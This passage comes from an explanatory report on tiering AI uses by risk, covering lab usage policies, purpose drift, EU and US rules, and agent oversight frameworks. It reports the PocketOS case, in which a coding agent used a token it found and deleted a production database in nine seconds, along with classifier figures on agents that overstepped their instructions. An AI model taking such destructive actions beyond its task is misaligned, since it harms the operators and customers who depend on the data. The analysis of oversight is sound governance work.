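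The new policy also ends an exemption for business-to-business interactions. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* applied the high-risk requirements only to outputs for consumers, so a recruitment firm could have argued that it was exempt because it sent its rankings of candidates only to employers. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, even if the recommendation is for another business.

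Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the changes to the high-risk requirements as clarifications, but removing that exemption appears to widen the tier considerably. Other changes narrow it. Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) reports that the previous version had seven broad categories, one of which covered automatically generated content for publication. The high-risk rules no longer require a news site that publishes articles written by Claude to have a person review them.

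### OpenAI's high-stakes actions

OpenAI words its rule as a prohibition. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, customers may not automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers any step that materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. OpenAI lists 12 areas as examples:

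- critical infrastructure and product safety components;
- education, employment and housing;
- financial activities and credit, and insurance;
- legal and medical matters;
- essential government services and migration;
- national security, intelligence and law enforcement, which OpenAI counts as one area.

The items in OpenAI's rule are only examples, so the rule works like the US government's open definition of high-impact AI, whereas Anthropic's 11 areas are closer to the EU's closed list. For example, a customer who uses a model to decide which families a charity evicts from an emergency shelter might argue with Anthropic about whether a shelter place is a "tenancy". OpenAI's rule would cover this use because of its effect on the families.

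OpenAI makes no exception for business-to-business uses. But its high-stakes rule, unlike Anthropic's, doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications or require the customer to tell people that AI was involved. A separate rule covers tools that give others tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, such as legal advice in many places. Companies that build or offer these tools must appropriately involve a licensed professional.

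The hiring specialist who reads the top 100 of 2,000 ranked applications never reviews the other 1,900. Anthropic lists rejecting candidates among its high-risk recommendations, so this review is hard to call meaningful under its policy. OpenAI requires human review but doesn't define it, so the employer could more easily argue that checking the shortlist is enough.

OpenAI treats national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses most strictly, requiring customers to get its review and approval before they use its models for these purposes. It can also grant specific partners exceptions to other restrictions after considering the partner, the use and the safeguards. Each approval covers only that partner, use and set of conditions, much like a bank's approval of a model for one purpose in one country.

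### What the labs can and can't observe

OpenAI used to know more about its customers' uses in advance. According to the changelog of its policies, until October 2022 developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications. In November it stopped requiring them to register applications and switched to automated and manual monitoring for violations. Without such a register, which is close to an inventory, customers have to tier their own uses, and a lab learns about a use mainly from what passes through its service.

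Monitoring software could recognise a high-risk use, such as an account uploading 2,000 CVs and asking for a ranking. But the human review happens later, in the customer's office. The lab can't normally see whether a qualified person read the ranking, or whether the applicants learned that AI was involved. Neither company's usage policy requires customers to keep records of their reviews or submit them to the lab.

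Monitoring may reveal more when the model also carries out the decision. If an agent ranks candidates and sends rejection emails three seconds later, the lab could see that nobody had time to review the rejections. The lab would have no such evidence if the customer copied the ranking into its own email system. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* applies the limits on automated decisions to ChatGPT agent too.

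Anthropic's previous policy allowed it to suspend a customer if it learned of a violation, while the new one requires only a suspicion, as Rijo points out. Anthropic can now also respond more mildly, with a warning or a limit on use. A lower standard of proof makes sense when Anthropic doesn't hold the evidence, but it also makes it easier to suspend a customer whose reviewers are doing their job.

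Published enforcement figures don't measure how well customers comply. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That total covers violations of several policies, including the company's rules on supported countries, so it can't be used to work out how many customers skipped a required review. A separate count of those customers would still include only the ones Anthropic caught.

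### What a high tier changes in practice

| | Who does the extra review | What they review | Who can stop the use | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI, with the product or customer team | The system, before release | Microsoft, though it doesn't specify who makes the final decision | Cases per year and some shares; no review times, staffing or refusals |
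| Meta | People, for novel or complex cases | The product or feature, before launch | Unclear since the 2025 changes | No official breakdown found; the 90% target comes from internal documents |
| Anthropic | A qualified person at the customer | Each high-risk recommendation, with some exceptions | The reviewer; Anthropic can suspend the account | Total banned accounts |
| OpenAI | A person at the customer | High-stakes actions | The customer; OpenAI can withdraw access | None in the policy on compliance with the high-stakes rule |

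The labs' version of a high tier can take far more work than Microsoft's, because people must review individual outputs. If a lender uses Claude to recommend decisions on 50,000 personal loans a year, and a loan officer spends six minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take 5,000 hours a year. An 80-hour review of the system before launch would take less than 2% of that time. The lender therefore has a strong reason to cut each review to a few seconds, and Anthropic would have trouble finding out.

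A review before launch helps only if the reviewers can delay the product. EMARKETER reported that Meta's privacy teams might lose that authority under the new process. Microsoft says the team behind its customer-service agent, Ask Microsoft, halts deployment if automated tests of safety and accuracy fall short of a fixed standard, but the company publishes no figures on how often this happens. Cowork went from limited release in late March 2026 to general release in June, but those dates don't show how long review delayed it, because the product was already in use during those months.

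Canada's federal government, a large deployer of AI outside the technology industry, publishes much more about how it tiers its systems than Microsoft or Meta does. Anyone can look up its scoring rules and the results for individual systems, so a reader can object that Level I is too low for the Employment Insurance workload system. Microsoft publishes the criteria that could make Copilot Health sensitive, but not its reviewers' assessment. Meta's questionnaire is internal, so Instagram users can't find out whether a person or a program cleared a new feature.

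## How do general-purpose systems escape a tier based on purpose?

Most tiering schemes rate a purpose that someone wrote down before launch. That works for a credit-scoring model, which can do little else. But users decide what a general-purpose system, such as a chat assistant, is for each time they make a request, so an organisation that approves such a system also approves uses that nobody has thought of yet.

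### From drafting letters to ranking applicants

In January, a hypothetical water company with 1,200 office staff approves a chat assistant for drafting letters and emails. A reviewer spends four hours on the form, notes that staff will read every draft before sending it, and puts the assistant in the lowest tier.

In April the complaints team starts pasting in long complaints and asking for summaries. At first the handlers check each summary against the original, but by summer most read only the summary. One customer mentions on her third page that she is on home dialysis and can't go without water. The summary leaves this out, and the company handles her case as a billing dispute.

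In September the company receives 300 applications for four jobs. A human resources (HR) officer uploads them all and asks for the 20 strongest, and nobody reads the other 280.

The company bought and installed nothing new at either step, so nothing prompted anyone to fill in another form. Its inventory still lists one low-tier use. The company is supposed to assign the tier again when a use changes, but the only people who know about the change think they are using an approved tool. This gradual change, known as purpose drift, is hard for managers to notice because each step looks small to the person taking it.

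West Midlands Police in England used material from a convenient tool to advise on a serious decision. In October 2025 the force was advising a safety group in Birmingham on whether fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, should attend a match at Aston Villa. On 16 October the group advised giving them no tickets, and the force then wrote a report to help the group reconsider. The chief inspector of constabulary's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) found that the report cited a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Someone at the force told the inspectors that the false reference came from a Microsoft Copilot search.

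The chief constable had told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI for the report. He later admitted the error in a letter to MPs, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. Computing describes the ban as partly informed by Copilot, but the report that Cooke examined came eight days after the group's first decision. Cooke also listed seven other inaccuracies in the report, without linking them to AI, and thought confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment.

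A Copilot search result became evidence in a decision about public safety, regardless of what the force had approved Copilot for. Some of the report's material had bypassed the unit that normally checks intelligence, and the head of the force told parliament that no AI was involved. The error came to light because the ban was a national controversy, and a similar error in an ordinary report might never have been found.

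### Ways around the tier

Purpose drift is easiest when an organisation approves a tool instead of a use. IT departments tend to work this way because licences, contracts and security checks all apply to the tool. A security reviewer mainly needs to know where the data goes, which may be the same for a draft letter and a set of job applications. Someone setting a tier needs to know what depends on the output, and that varies with the use.

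Approved software can also gain new purposes when its vendor adds a feature. Suppose the water company bought an HR package to store applications, and a later update puts an AI "match score" next to each name. The company never decided to score applicants, but its recruiters now see the scores every day. In the EU, the vendor should have classified this feature before selling it. Elsewhere, the customer may have to discover the feature before anyone classifies it. A contract could require the vendor to announce new AI features and deliver them switched off.

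A different problem arises when a vendor's terms of use exclude a high-risk use that customers pursue anyway. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission separates a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. If a vendor clearly rules out ranking applicants and the HR officer does it regardless, she has misused the product, which can itself stay out of the high-risk class. The exclusion shifts responsibility to her employer without protecting the 280 applicants.

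The US government has a reason to treat common products collectively: there are too many instances to list. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) called individual reports on every instance of off-the-shelf AI "impracticable" and named 20 common uses that federal agencies could report together. They include:

- generating first drafts of documents;
- summarising the key points of a long report;
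- prioritising and categorising incoming emails;
- generating code;
- managing internal help desk tickets.

An agency certified these uses on a form, and could report a use once even if many offices had it. It still had to report any high-impact use individually. This saves considerable work, since an individual entry can require details of the system's outputs, data, vendor and handling of personal information. A few thousand entries for uses such as editing emails would also make the inventory harder to read.

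But the exception for high-impact uses works only if someone notices them, and an agency that reports uses collectively has one less occasion to examine each one. Sorting emails is harmless in a press office, but in an office that receives appeals from people who have lost their benefits, it could determine who waits another month. Agencies can make this distinction when they look. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported "Summarization of Clinical Data" as a high-impact use, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, although summarising a long report is on OMB's list of common uses.

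### The EU's rules for models

The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, but general-purpose models by their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. A model here is the trained software that a chat assistant runs on. Because the Act regulates models directly, some duties apply before any user has chosen a purpose.

The main measure is training compute, the number of operations used to train the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models may be exempt from some of these duties.

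The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose a systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious damage across the EU. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Providers of models above the threshold must also test them against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

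The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, so the presumption is rebuttable, like the one in the US list of high-impact uses. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The threshold was still 10^25 in the Act's consolidated text of 27 July.

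Unlike the high-risk duties, these rules are already enforceable. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Training compute, like the AI labs' capability thresholds, can't show which tier a use belongs in. Rules for models can reduce the number of bad answers and give customers better information about a model's limits, but someone still has to notice that the water company has started using its system to rank people.

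### Who is responsible for the new purpose?

Under *Article 25* of the EU AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the purpose of another company's system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, gives the example of a Swiss bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to set the credit rating of someone living in the EU and sends that person the result.

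Becoming a provider this way takes no technical work. The water company might become the provider of a high-risk *system* just by asking an assistant to rank applicants. It would then have all of a provider's duties, including a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements), for software it didn't write and can't inspect. By contrast, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider of the *model* only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25, which hardly any customer could afford.

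The original vendor must normally supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider enough access to test the system. But this duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The water company would then have a provider's responsibilities without the right to this information and access.

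The European Commission's draft guidelines make it harder for vendors to reach that position. If a vendor presents an assistant as useful for almost everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the whole system as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's advertising promotes them. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls this effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems and says it may set a high bar, because many vendors advertise their assistants for recruitment or legal research.

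DLA Piper starts from the position that the user, not the provider, defines the purpose of a general assistant. The Act's text supports the Commission here, because the intended purpose is the one stated in the provider's documents. A user can change that purpose but doesn't set the original one.

Who is responsible could therefore depend on the vendor's brochure. If it shows a manager using the assistant to shortlist candidates, the system is probably high-risk from the start, and the vendor has the provider's duties. If the vendor clearly excludes hiring in all its materials, the water company becomes the provider. The HR officer's request and its effect on the applicants are the same in both cases. Anthropic and OpenAI let customers use their models in hiring if a person reviews the results. Under the draft, that looks more like permission with a safeguard than an exclusion.

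It is also unclear how much use amounts to a change of purpose. A single request may not be enough, but ranking every applicant for a year surely would be. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this before the high-risk duties begin.

### When low-tier uses fail together

Even if every use is in the right tier, rating each one separately can hide how much depends on a single model. According to Government Executive, 102 of the 3,611 uses reported individually in the 2025 federal inventory ran on a version of Copilot. The real number is probably higher, since agencies could certify common uses collectively.

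Another 25 entries named Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered agencies to end their contracts with the company and stop using its software. The order affected all 25 uses, even though the dispute had nothing to do with how well Claude performed in them.

An error in one use of a general-purpose system can also end its other uses. The Jewish Chronicle reported that West Midlands Police stopped using Copilot "until further notice" after the error about a nonexistent football match. Anyone at the force who relied on it for routine letters lost it too.

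Wrong answers are harder to notice than a withdrawn tool. Suppose a company has 200 low-tier uses, each with a 2% chance a year of a failure that costs $5,000. The table compares two extremes, one where the uses fail independently and one where every failure comes from the model they share.

| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 1.8% | 98% |
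| Chance that more than 10 uses fail in a year | 0.25% | 2% |
| Loss if all 200 fail | $1 million, but this practically never happens | $1 million, in one year out of 50 |

No single use comes near a materiality threshold of, say, $500,000, but the shared model is well above it. The company's incident record would also be misleading. If failures had separate causes, the company would see about four small ones a year and could learn from them, but with a shared cause it would probably see none for decades and could easily conclude that its low-tier uses were safe.

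Most companies will be between these extremes, because many failures come from how staff use a model or what data they give it. Even if the model causes only a tenth of each use's failures, the company still has a 0.2% chance each year of losing $1 million at once. The loss could be larger if the company uses the model to check its own work. A model that misreads a type of complaint when summarising it may well misread it again when checking the summary.

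US bank regulators ask for this kind of aggregate view in SR 26-2, but exclude generative AI from that guidance. A company can still take an aggregate view of a shared generative model by giving it its own entry in the inventory, adding up the exposure of every use that depends on it, and rating the total. It could then test a sample of those uses whenever the vendor updates the model. Twenty half-hour tests would take 10 hours per update, which is little time for protecting 200 uses.

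### Remedies and what they miss

Suppose the water company finds that its staff use the assistant for 40 purposes, three of which are material. As before, a full review takes 80 hours and a light one takes 4.

The company could rate the assistant by its worst plausible use. This is the safest assumption when nobody knows what staff will ask for, and Microsoft does something similar when it considers foreseeable misuse of its own products. But a full review of all 40 purposes would take 3,200 hours, mostly spent on harmless uses. The company could instead review the assistant once, for 80 hours, but reviewers would test it in general, without the complaints or applications that would expose its faults. Almost any chat assistant could plausibly rank applicants, so the method would put nearly all of them in the top tier and would not help the company choose between them.

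Approving each use separately would take only 388 hours, with 240 for the three material uses and 148 for the other 37. But this approach depends on staff reporting new uses, and the HR officer didn't realise she had started one. The company could make new uses easier to recognise by asking for a new approval whenever the assistant evaluates people, or whenever staff rely on its summary instead of reading the original. Those two rules would have covered both the job applications and the complaints, if staff remembered them.

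A technical restriction doesn't depend on staff remembering a rule. The company could turn off bulk uploads or have the assistant refuse to compare candidates, much as Microsoft made Copilot Cowork refuse to evaluate individual employees' performance. But a restriction also blocks useful work. If the 1,200 staff make 10 requests each a day, a filter that wrongly stops 1% of them interrupts about 120 legitimate tasks daily. A filter also can't easily tell a harmless summary from a harmful one, since the assistant summarizes a newsletter the same way it summarizes a complaint. And staff who find the tool too restrictive may paste the applications into a personal account on their phones, where the company can't see what they do.

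Finally, the company could leave the assistant open and monitor how people use it. Suppose one request in 2,000, or 6 a day, belongs to an unapproved material use, and software flags 90% of these along with 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would get about 125 flags a day, only 5 or 6 of them correct, and checking them at two minutes each would take more than 1,000 hours a year. Looking for patterns takes less staff time, since 300 CVs uploaded in one afternoon stand out without anyone reading them. But monitoring covers only the request and the answer, so staff can't tell from the logs whether a handler read the original complaint after the summary. Monitoring also intrudes on employees' privacy, and it may detect the CV ranking only after 280 people have received rejections.

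Which remedy is worth adopting depends on how often staff start using a general-purpose system for material purposes. The US federal inventory doesn't show this, because OMB asked agencies about each system's purpose, outputs and vendor, but not about how many people used it or how many requests they made.

For most organisations, approving each use seems the best basis, because it takes little effort and the tier still describes a specific use. Restrictions make sense for the few functions that an organisation never wants, and monitoring can find uses that staff didn't report. The water company could also read a random sample of requests to estimate how many unapproved material uses it misses. If staff read 500 requests and find none, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.6%. At 12,000 requests a day, that could still mean up to 72 unapproved material uses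 daily.

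## How do AI agents escape fixed tiers, and what could replace them?

An AI agent can outgrow its tier even without purpose drift. It can keep doing exactly what its form describes while it gains permissions, handles more cases or passes work to other agents.

### What changes when a system acts

If a bank's chat assistant drafts a wrong reply about a refund, the mistake stays in the draft until an employee sends it. But when an agent pays the refund itself, the harm depends on several factors that a form about the system's purpose may not cover.

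An agent's permissions limit the harm it can do. An agent that can only read account histories can't pay anyone, however badly it misjudges a complaint. Reversibility determines how much of the harm lasts. A bank can usually correct a credit to its own customer's account, but it may never recover a payment to an account elsewhere. A faster agent can do more harm before staff notice a fault. At seven refunds a minute, an agent will have paid 1,260 after three hours.

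Agents also work in chains of steps, and a chain can be dangerous even when no single step is. Updating a customer's address and sending a replacement card are both routine, but an agent that does both for a caller who has stolen the customer's password mails a working card to a thief. Errors also add up. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one error.

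An AI agent can create vulnerabilities in a bank without malfunctioning, by taking an unexpected action in pursuit of its assigned goal (Galletti, 2026, *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*). These vulnerabilities may be hard to spot in real time, and they can compound if the agent keeps working.

Most of what agents do today is fairly harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface appeared irreversible. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, so the figure is approximate. At that rate, agents that take 10,000 actions a day would still take about 80 irreversible ones.

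### Ten thousand small refunds

Suppose the bank lets an agent refund fees and disputed card charges of up to $50 without approval. The person who fills in the form considers the worst mistake the agent could make, a wrong refund of $50, and puts the agent in the lowest tier.

The agent pays 100 refunds a day in its trial and 10,000 a day after the bank offers it to all customers. The exposure grows from $5,000 a day to $500,000, although each refund is still immaterial and the agent's purpose, permissions and model are the same. If the bank counts a loss of $500,000 as serious, the agent could now cause a serious loss in a single day.

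Expected loss is lower than exposure because most of the refunds will be correct. If the average refund is $30 and 2% are wrong, the bank loses $6,000 a day, or about $2.2 million a year. This is a steady cost that the bank can measure and decide whether to accept. The $500,000 exposure is what the bank could lose if something such as a faulty instruction, or a phrase that customers discover and share online, made the agent pay everyone the maximum. One agent makes all 10,000 decisions, so a single fault can affect all of them on the same day.

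A better estimate of the exposure multiplies three numbers:

limit per refund × refunds per hour × hours until someone stops the agent.

At about 417 refunds an hour, the bank could lose $500,000 if staff check the totals once a day, but about $21,000 if they check every hour. Hourly checks therefore reduce the possible loss as much as lowering the refund limit from $50 to about $2 would, and customers still get their refunds.

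A customer who wants $400 back can also get around the $50 limit by asking for $50 eight times, unless the agent or the payment system adds up the requests.

### New tools, other agents and new models

An agent's permissions often grow after approval. Suppose a team at the bank connects the refund agent to the address system to help customers whose letters went astray. A reviewer who considers only the new tool will think it harmless and miss what the agent can do with addresses and cards together. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of tools, from 10 pairs with 5 tools to 45 with 10. But new permissions should be the easiest change to catch, because someone in IT usually has to grant them. The bank could require a new rating before the access goes live.

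An agent can get around its limit by delegating, without any change to its own permissions. If the refund agent can send cases to a disputes agent that may credit up to $2,000, a customer who persuades the first agent may get 40 times its limit from the second. The disputes agent's reviewers may have assumed that its requests would come from trained staff. Security specialists call a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". The usual remedy is to attach the original limit to the request, so that the refund agent can't obtain more through another agent than it could pay itself. The European Commission's draft guidelines can count linked agents as one system, which offers a precedent for rating such agents together.

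A model update can change the agent's behaviour without changing anything in the inventory. Suppose customers make 16,000 requests a day and the agent grants 10,000 of them. The vendor replaces the model, and the new version applies the instruction "be fair to loyal customers" more generously and grants 12,000. The extra 2,000 grants raise the bank's exposure by $100,000 a day. A more capable model may also use permissions that the old one had but never used. The bank can ask the vendor to keep the old version available, then run both versions on 1,000 past requests before switching. If the old version grants 625 and the new one grants 750, the bank will see the increase before it affects customers.

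### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a Utah company, makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for the company deleted the production database that its customers depended on. The agent ran in Cursor, a program for writing code, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and the deletion took about nine seconds. The backups that PocketOS could see at Railway became inaccessible at the same time, and its latest backup elsewhere was about three months old.

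In *9 seconds*, Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC until 2025, uses the case to argue for accident reports like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which look for causes throughout a system instead of someone to blame. He produced a prototype report from public sources only, with help from two AI models, and calls its findings provisional.

According to the prototype, the agent found a token (a digital key) among the files it was working on. The token had far more authority than the task needed, including over production data. Railway's programming interface deleted data immediately, although its website and command-line tool had stricter safeguards. A person with the same token could have done the same damage, so the weakness predated the agent. But the agent deleted the data much faster, and without any coherent instruction from its operator.

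Most current schemes would probably have put this agent in a low tier beforehand. Writing code isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and OMB named it among the common uses that US agencies could report collectively. A scorecard based on the declared purpose would have scored it low on reliance, because developers normally check code before they release it.

Hsu proposes tiers based on autonomy instead. On his scale, PocketOS thought it had a Tier 3 agent, a development assistant that could act only outside production. It actually had a Tier 4 or 5 agent, depending on the session's settings, because the token gave it access to production and no effective safeguard prevented the deletion. Hsu wants banks to classify an agent by what it could do if it failed in a foreseeable way.

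That would have given the right answer here, as Hsu points out, but the case is weak evidence for the scale because he presented the tiers together with the accident. It can't show how well they would handle an accident he hadn't seen. The scale would also have helped only if someone had found the token. Anyone filling in a form that asked whether the agent could reach production would presumably have sincerely answered "no". To get the right tier, PocketOS would have had to search the agent's working files for keys and check what each one could do.

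The label "coding assistant" hid a large difference in risk. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes a similar error from finance in the early 2000s, when the market and regulators treated everything with an AAA credit rating as low-risk, from corporate debt to slices of complex mortgage pools. Broad classes like these let errors persist and build up because nothing looks wrong until the riskier members fail.

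### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, with a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", following the September executive order. In a footnote, it defines the term as the technologies that the law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", a definition that also covers a bank's existing chatbot.

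The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic AI, which the revised model risk guidance explicitly excluded (Orrick, 2026). Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, by the "transfer of agency" (in effect, how far the system decides and acts in the bank's place) and by the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

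Unlike Singapore's approach for financial firms, this one doesn't factor in complexity, so a language model that summarises meetings would normally rank below the refund agent, even if the agent were only a short list of rules.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists more detailed factors a bank could consider: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, scope of permissions and interdependencies. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. The address tool would fall under permissions, and the link to the disputes agent under interdependencies. A model update would need a new assessment if the bank considers it material, but the bank may not know whether it is material until it has tested the new version.

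Volume isn't on that list, although a bank could count it under financial impact. The framework does include volume among the factors for deciding how closely people should be involved. It distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human *on* the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Nobody watching the PocketOS agent could have intervened in practice, because the deletion took only nine seconds.

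The OCC groups the framework's 16 components into six pillars. The last column below applies them to the hypothetical refund agent.

| Pillar | What it concerns | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may carry out | It may refund fees and charges, but not change addresses |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Up to $500,000 a day in wrong payments |
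| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | The payment system limits each customer's total |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager sees the hourly totals |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures while business continues | Staff can switch it off and pay refunds by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testers submit false claims every month |

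The document's third section adds illustrative tier definitions and an illustrative method for sorting uses into them. The document contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But examiners have instructions to tailor their work to the materiality of each use, so a bank that puts its refund agent in the lowest tier should expect an examiner to ask why, even though the choice breaks no rule.

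The framework is weaker on risks that several uses share. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and says it isn't implying any requirement to aggregate AI risk. The first point makes sense, since a wrong payment costs the same whether a person or an agent made it. But rating each agent under credit, payments or compliance could leave nobody responsible for a failure of the model they share. Morrison Foerster does list concentrations among the items a bank's internal reports may include, so a careful bank can record the problem there.

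The OCC plans to update the framework regularly, but it supervises only some US banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, the state agencies' umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers, which state examiners may use. A state-chartered bank and a national bank with identical agents could therefore face different tiers.

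### Singapore's framework and scales of autonomy

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which is separate from the financial regulator, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and applies to organisations in any industry. The authority advises them to assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly.

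Like the OCC, the authority counts reversibility, autonomy and access to data and other systems as risk factors, but it puts more emphasis on restricting the agent from the start. It says an organisation should choose suitable tasks, give the agent only the tools and data it needs, and decide at which points a person must approve an action. For the refund agent, this could mean removing its access to addresses instead of moving it up a tier for having it. The framework lists factors to weigh but doesn't set numbered tiers, so two organisations that follow it could still rank the same agent differently.

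Scales of autonomy are easier to apply but measure something narrower. The best known is SAE J3016, an engineering standard that divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, based on how much of the driving the system does and when a person has to take over. At Level 2 the driver must supervise constantly, while at Level 4 the car doesn't need a person to take over within the conditions it was designed for. Hsu bases his proposal for banks on this standard. His tiers depend on an agent's ability to initiate, execute and complete actions that affect a bank's systems, customers, controls or legal obligations, whatever the product is called.

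*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A company could make a very capable model ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone.

| Scheme | What it measures | How the refund agent would rate |
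|---|---|---|
| OCC framework | Consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight | Probably high at 10,000 refunds a day |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Factors affecting how likely and how damaging a failure is | No fixed level; the bank should limit its tools and set approval points |
| Hsu's tiers | Ability to initiate, execute and complete actions that matter | Fairly high, because it completes payments |
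| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Observer, the highest level, if staff only monitor it |

An autonomy level alone is a poor guide to how much review a use needs. An agent that reorders printer paper without asking anyone is more autonomous than one that prepares $5 million transfers for a manager to approve, but the second could do far more damage. Autonomy levels work better for cars because any car on a public road can kill someone, so an engineer can learn a lot about the risk from the level of automation. The potential harm from office work varies much more. A bank can use autonomy as one criterion, as the OCC suggests, but it still has to consider what the agent is used for.

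### Rating actions instead of agents

Organizations could rate each action instead of giving each agent one tier. The bank could let the refund agent pay up to $20 by itself, require an employee to approve anything above that, and forbid it to close accounts. The agent then doesn't need the strictest review for everything it does just because a few of its actions are risky.

Rating each action separately can save a lot of work. If an employee spent one minute on every refund, 10,000 refunds a day would take 167 hours, or about 21 full-time staff. If only the 2,000 refunds above $20 needed approval, that would take 33 hours, or about four staff. But dishonest customers would have more reason to split a large refund request into smaller ones, and would soon learn to keep each one under $20. Rating actions separately also doesn't prevent harmful sequences of harmless steps, unless the rules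 take into account what the agent did earlier.

Another objection is that constant approval requests can make users pay less attention to what they approve, a problem that Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) calls "approval fatigue." *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users skipped requests altogether, using full automatic approval, in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

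These figures suggest, but don't prove, that people approve dangerous actions carelessly. If 93% of requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 93% of requests. Someone who rejected 7% at random would have the same approval rate but catch only 7% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may be watching the work and stepping in when needed, which could be a better use of their attention than approving each action. The figures come from coding, where users often know the work well, and an employee approving refunds for strangers may behave differently.

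*Oversight Has a Capacity* finds that safety can fall when people get too many requests, which is a stronger reason to limit them. A bank can test its staff by planting refunds that clearly break the rules.

There are two main ways to reduce permission requests. One is to confine the agent to a space where it can do little harm. Anthropic reported that such a "sandbox", which restricts the files and networks its coding agent can reach, cut requests by 84% in internal use. The other is to have software classify each action and block the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's tests for auto mode, this software wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Such a classifier is useful where the alternative is no check at all, but its miss rate is too high for deleting a production database, so a person should still make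 that decision.

### Capping the total

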